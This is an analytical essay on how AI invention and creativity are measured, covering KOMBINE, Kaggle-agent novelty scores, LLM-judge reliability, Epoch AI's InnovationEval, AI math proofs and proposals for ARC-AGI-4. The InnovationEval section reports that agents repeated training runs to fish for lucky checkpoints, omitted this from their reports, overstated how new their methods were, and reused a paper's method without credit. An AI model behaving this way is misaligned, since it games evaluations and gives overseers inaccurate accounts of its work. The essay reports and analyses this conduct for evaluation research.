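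But whether a description is valid can be a matter of opinion. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate material with air pockets made by living gas exchange. The judges rejected this because it fits only bread. They accepted Claude Opus 4.6's answer, in which an activating agent makes an inert substance rise into a structured, energy-rich product, although nothing obviously rises in photosynthesis.

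The models also sometimes invented similar things. For the pair democracy and banking, Claude Fable 5 invented "vote insurance" and Claude Fable 5.1 invented a "legitimacy stress test", both of which protect votes and depend on an electoral commission. About 20% of inventions shared at least two properties with another model's invention for the same pair. The share was 37.3% for blends and 2.6% for inventions by analogy. A model can therefore produce an idea that is new to it but that several other models would also have produced.

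Seventy-five online participants did worse than nearly every model, producing valid analogies 32.9% of the time and valid blends 12.8% of the time. Skipped questions counted as zero, and scientists or artists might have done better. The comparison is also weak evidence about useful invention, because nobody had to use the results. The whale groomer drone passes if the idea is coherent, even if it has no practical use.

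### Novelty and performance in machine learning

Machine learning contests give a firmer measure of worth because each has a leaderboard. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) had AI agents compete in ten past Kaggle contests. The agents used GPT-5 or Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, and had eight hours and up to ten attempts per run.

The researchers measured the worth of an attempt by how much of the distance to the best human score it covered:

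Impact = (attempt's score − baseline score) / (best human score − baseline score)

If the contest's sample entry scores 0.60 and the best human entry 0.90, an attempt that scores 0.84 has an impact of 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.8.

They scored two kinds of novelty from 0 to 4, using Boden's terms. For P-creativity, they compared an attempt with earlier attempts in the same run. This is looser than Boden's definition, since a method the model learned in training counts as new the first time the agent tries it. For H-creativity, they compared the attempt with public human solutions to the same contest, which numbered from 877 to 3,747. Software picked the most similar ones, and GPT-5 judged how different the agent's approach was.

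By this measure, the GPT-5 agent's average novelty was 1.42, nearly twice the 0.74 of human gold medalists, but only about 21% of its runs scored well enough for any medal. Among people, novelty rose with success, from 0.29 for bronze medalists to 0.74 for gold. For the agents, changes in P-creativity from one attempt to the next were almost uncorrelated with changes in impact.

In one run, on recognizing diseases in cassava leaves, the agent got stuck. It started with a conventional method and reached the top H-creativity score of 4 within a few attempts. It kept refining that approach, but the accuracy stayed the same for six attempts in a row.

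Bhushan and colleagues also scored solutions that agents had written for a different contest with another type of data. These averaged 2.39 for novelty, well above the average for the agents' solutions to the right problem. The researchers take this as evidence that the agents were not just diverging at random. It also shows that a solution can score high on novelty because it is unrelated to the task, so a novelty score means little without a measure of the solution's worth.

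*InnoGym* also reports the two separately, on 18 tasks. But according to Bhushan and colleagues, it compares each solution with only one to seven human solutions, so an ordinary method could look new if it isn't among them.

### How results depend on the judge

Bhushan and colleagues had three people rate 300 attempts for P-creativity, then compared several automatic measures of novelty with these ratings to find out which to trust. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the attempts exactly as the raters did.

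| Measure of novelty | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.73 |
| Distance in meaning from the most similar earlier attempt | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model, as judge | 0.54 |
| Share of extracted concepts not seen before | 0.51 |
| Average distance in meaning from all earlier attempts | 0.50 |
| Cost of adding the attempt to a graph of similar ones | −0.33 |

The fourth measure comes closest to counting new concepts. A small model lists the algorithmic concepts in each attempt, and software calculates the share that had not appeared before. But "boosted trees" and "gradient boosting" can be counted as two concepts, and a minor adjustment counts as much as a new approach. These problems may explain why the measure does worse than a good judge. The last measure tends to rank attempts in the opposite order from people, so an evaluator who used it would reverse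 many conclusions.

The ratings cover only novelty within a run, so they give less support to the comparison with medal winners, which also relied on GPT-5's judgment. But GPT-5 did not seem to favor its own work. Compared with DeepSeek V3.2, a second judge, it was more generous to Qwen's attempts than to its own.

KOMBINE's count of repeated inventions also depends on how it defines a repeat. It treats two properties as the same if their similarity in meaning exceeds a threshold, and counts two inventions as repeats if they share at least two such properties. Under this rule, 20% of the inventions are repeats. If one shared property were enough, about 65% would be. Blends repeat more often than analogies under either rule.

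Judges can agree and still be wrong. AlienBench's three judges agreed closely on total scores, but Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen note that similar training data could make models agree for reasons unrelated to the scoring rules. Even when all three of KOMBINE's judges agreed, they matched human judgment only 75% of the time. Such judges may still rank models well over many questions, but they are not reliable enough to decide whether a particular idea is a real invention.

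Research ideas seem harder to judge than contest entries, because the judge has to know what a field has already tried. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, found that language models gave reasons much like those of human experts but often reached different verdicts on novelty. A model's convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that its verdict is right. *InnoEval* reports closer agreement with experts from a system that searches for related work and then consults simulated reviewers with different backgrounds.

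Experts may also mean different things by novelty. The University of Sussex's *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot novel scientific research* describes a project in which more than 41,000 experts assessed 37,480 recent papers. The organizers deliberately did not define novelty in advance, which allows for different kinds of it. But a tool that matches the experts' ratings has learned what they recognize as new, and may miss a concept whose importance nobody sees yet.

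### Rediscovering a research method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests invention without asking a judge for a novelty score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose a recent research paper that the models had not seen and asked them to improve on the paper's starting point. The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Any new technique with gains similar to SDPO's would count.

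GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next. Sol did best, achieving 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline on a generous assessment. Its method slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when the methods were compared over similar amounts of time. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, 15% of the gain would mean a score of 51.5. The improvement also seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

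Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its report, and Sol's report omitted its reruns. Both agents also presented their methods as newer than they were. Anyone scoring the inventions from the agents' own descriptions would have missed these problems.

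Part of the difficulty must lie in carrying out an idea, since knowing the idea was not enough to match the original result. The low scores therefore do not show that the agents lacked ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the work, both appeared to remember the SDPO paper from training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without mentioning its source, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper's text.

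This makes the test a good measure of whether agents can do a whole research project but a poor measure of invention alone. Such a test can also lose its value quickly, as the later models show, because a published method soon becomes part of the training data. The test covers only one paper so far, but Epoch AI plans to repeat the exercise with others.

### Mathematical discoveries

Solving a famous open problem is stronger evidence of worth, because mathematicians had agreed long before that they wanted the answer. Faisal reports that ARC Prize singled out two results from 2026. OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of a fluid under an outside force. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

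ARC Prize draws a limited conclusion from them. It argues that leading AI systems can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them, which takes the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3. In its view, the systems still lack the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones, a shortfall called the "invention gap".

The distinction is useful but less clear than it sounds, because solving a formalized problem may require a new concept. Mathematicians had long asked a precise question: whether a general formula using arithmetic and roots could solve equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that there is no such formula. A few years later, Évariste Galois explained which equations can be solved this way, and in doing so introduced the idea of a group, which Abel's proof had not needed but which became central to much of later mathematics.

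We therefore can't tell from a proof's correctness whether its author invented a concept. Proof-checking programs accept familiar and original definitions alike. To classify the two AI results, mathematicians would have to identify any new definitions, work out how much longer the proofs would be without them, and see whether later work uses them. The first two steps are possible once a proof is available, but the third may take years. For the Riemann hypothesis, they would also have to separate Claude's contribution from Alpöge's.

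One reply to ARC Prize is that these discoveries already count as inventions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which people had sought since 1859, is new to humanity and valuable. If it is also surprising, it meets Boden's definition, whether or not it introduces any new terms. This seems right about invention in the broad sense, since it would be strange to call a minor new term inventive but not such a proof. But producing an ingenious proof is a different achievement from producing a new concept, and it does not establish that a system can produce new concepts.

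GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture in July but achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain in InnovationEval. This fits ARC Prize's view, since a conjecture, unlike a research project, is already formalized. But progress on a proof is also easier to check. Sol could check a proof step by reasoning about it, while a training run took hours of computing and its result might be partly luck. Sol's weakness may be in learning from slow, noisy evidence, and a test with clearer feedback would help distinguish this from a lack of new ideas.

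### Whether models can make the leap

Zahavy's argument that language models cannot leap to new premises, as Einstein did, would explain why an invention gap exists. The mathematical proofs do not refute it. The mathematical axioms and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis were available at the start, so the task was to connect them. The problem does not specify which intermediate claims or constructions to use, so a prover still has to guess, but the prover can test a guess by trying to complete the proof. Einstein's premises could not be proved this way, so physicists had to test them by comparing their consequences with observations.

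GPT-6 Astra's results in the ARC-AGI-3 games are a bigger problem for Zahavy's argument. After a few moves, a player has to guess a rule or goal that goes beyond anything it has observed, and Astra did this well in games it had not seen. Zahavy could fairly answer that the games use core knowledge, so a player chooses among familiar kinds of rule, whereas the curvature of space and time was not a familiar explanation of gravity. But that answer changes his claim from one about what models are structurally unable to do to one about how unfamiliar a premise has to be before models fail to invent it.

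KOMBINE's results also look more like a weakness than an inability. The models often failed to find an abstract description that fitted two unrelated things, but at least one model succeeded on every pair. Finding a description that fits both bread and photosynthesis is much easier than finding the premises of general relativity, so the test cannot rule out a limit on harder problems. Zahavy's claim would gain support if models kept improving at familiar research but made no progress on problems that need new premises.

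Another reply to the invention gap is that rare new concepts matter less than the skilled use of old ones. Schapiro and colleagues offer some support for this, citing research that influential papers tend to combine ideas from more distant fields, which Boden calls combinational creativity. In the Kaggle contests, the GPT-5 agent's ideas were already unusual, but its results were mediocre. In InnovationEval, agents could not make full use of a good idea even when they had it. Better execution would have helped in both cases, while more novelty might not have.

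The reply is probably right for most work. It is weaker for science over long periods, because someone had to invent the old concepts that researchers now find useful. Every researcher who uses groups builds on the work of Galois, and a count of papers would show thousands of skilled applications for each such invention. The reply gives a good reason not to treat the invention gap as proof that AI research will stall, but the gap is still worth testing.

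### What ARC-AGI-4 would have to solve

After GPT-6 Astra's result in September, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Faisal reports that the foundation now aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Case and Danger also describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, and sketch how to extend their AlexNot program to it.

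These accounts give the aim of the test but not how to score it. If the designers decide in advance which concept a system should invent, they have written another test of discovery. If they ask judges to rate originality, the test has the same problems as AlienBench and KOMBINE.

Examiners could instead measure how useful a concept is on hidden tasks. Suppose each system studies 20 puzzles and may define up to three new operations. The examiner gives these operations to a standard search program, which tries to solve 100 hidden puzzles with a fixed amount of computing. If the program solves 30 without the new operations and 70 with them, the system gets credit for 40. Useless operations would slow the search and could bring the result below 30. Two systems could invent different operations and get the same credit. The limit of three would stop a script from submitting thousands of operations.

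The puzzles would need to come from an unfamiliar world. In ordinary string puzzles, a model could define reversal because it already knew the concept. An invented world makes it harder to reuse a concept from the training data, although a model could still adapt one. Human participants could propose operations under the same limits, with enough time and pay to make a serious attempt, which AlienBench's participants arguably lacked.

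The choice of hidden puzzles would still influence which inventions succeed. If one designer wrote all 100 with the same operation in mind, the test would mostly reward guessing that operation. Using several designers who had not agreed on operations would reduce this problem. The test would also give no credit to a concept such as negative numbers if it were useful mainly for problems not included among the puzzles. The foundation could partly correct for this by keeping every submitted concept and rescoring it on puzzles written years later.
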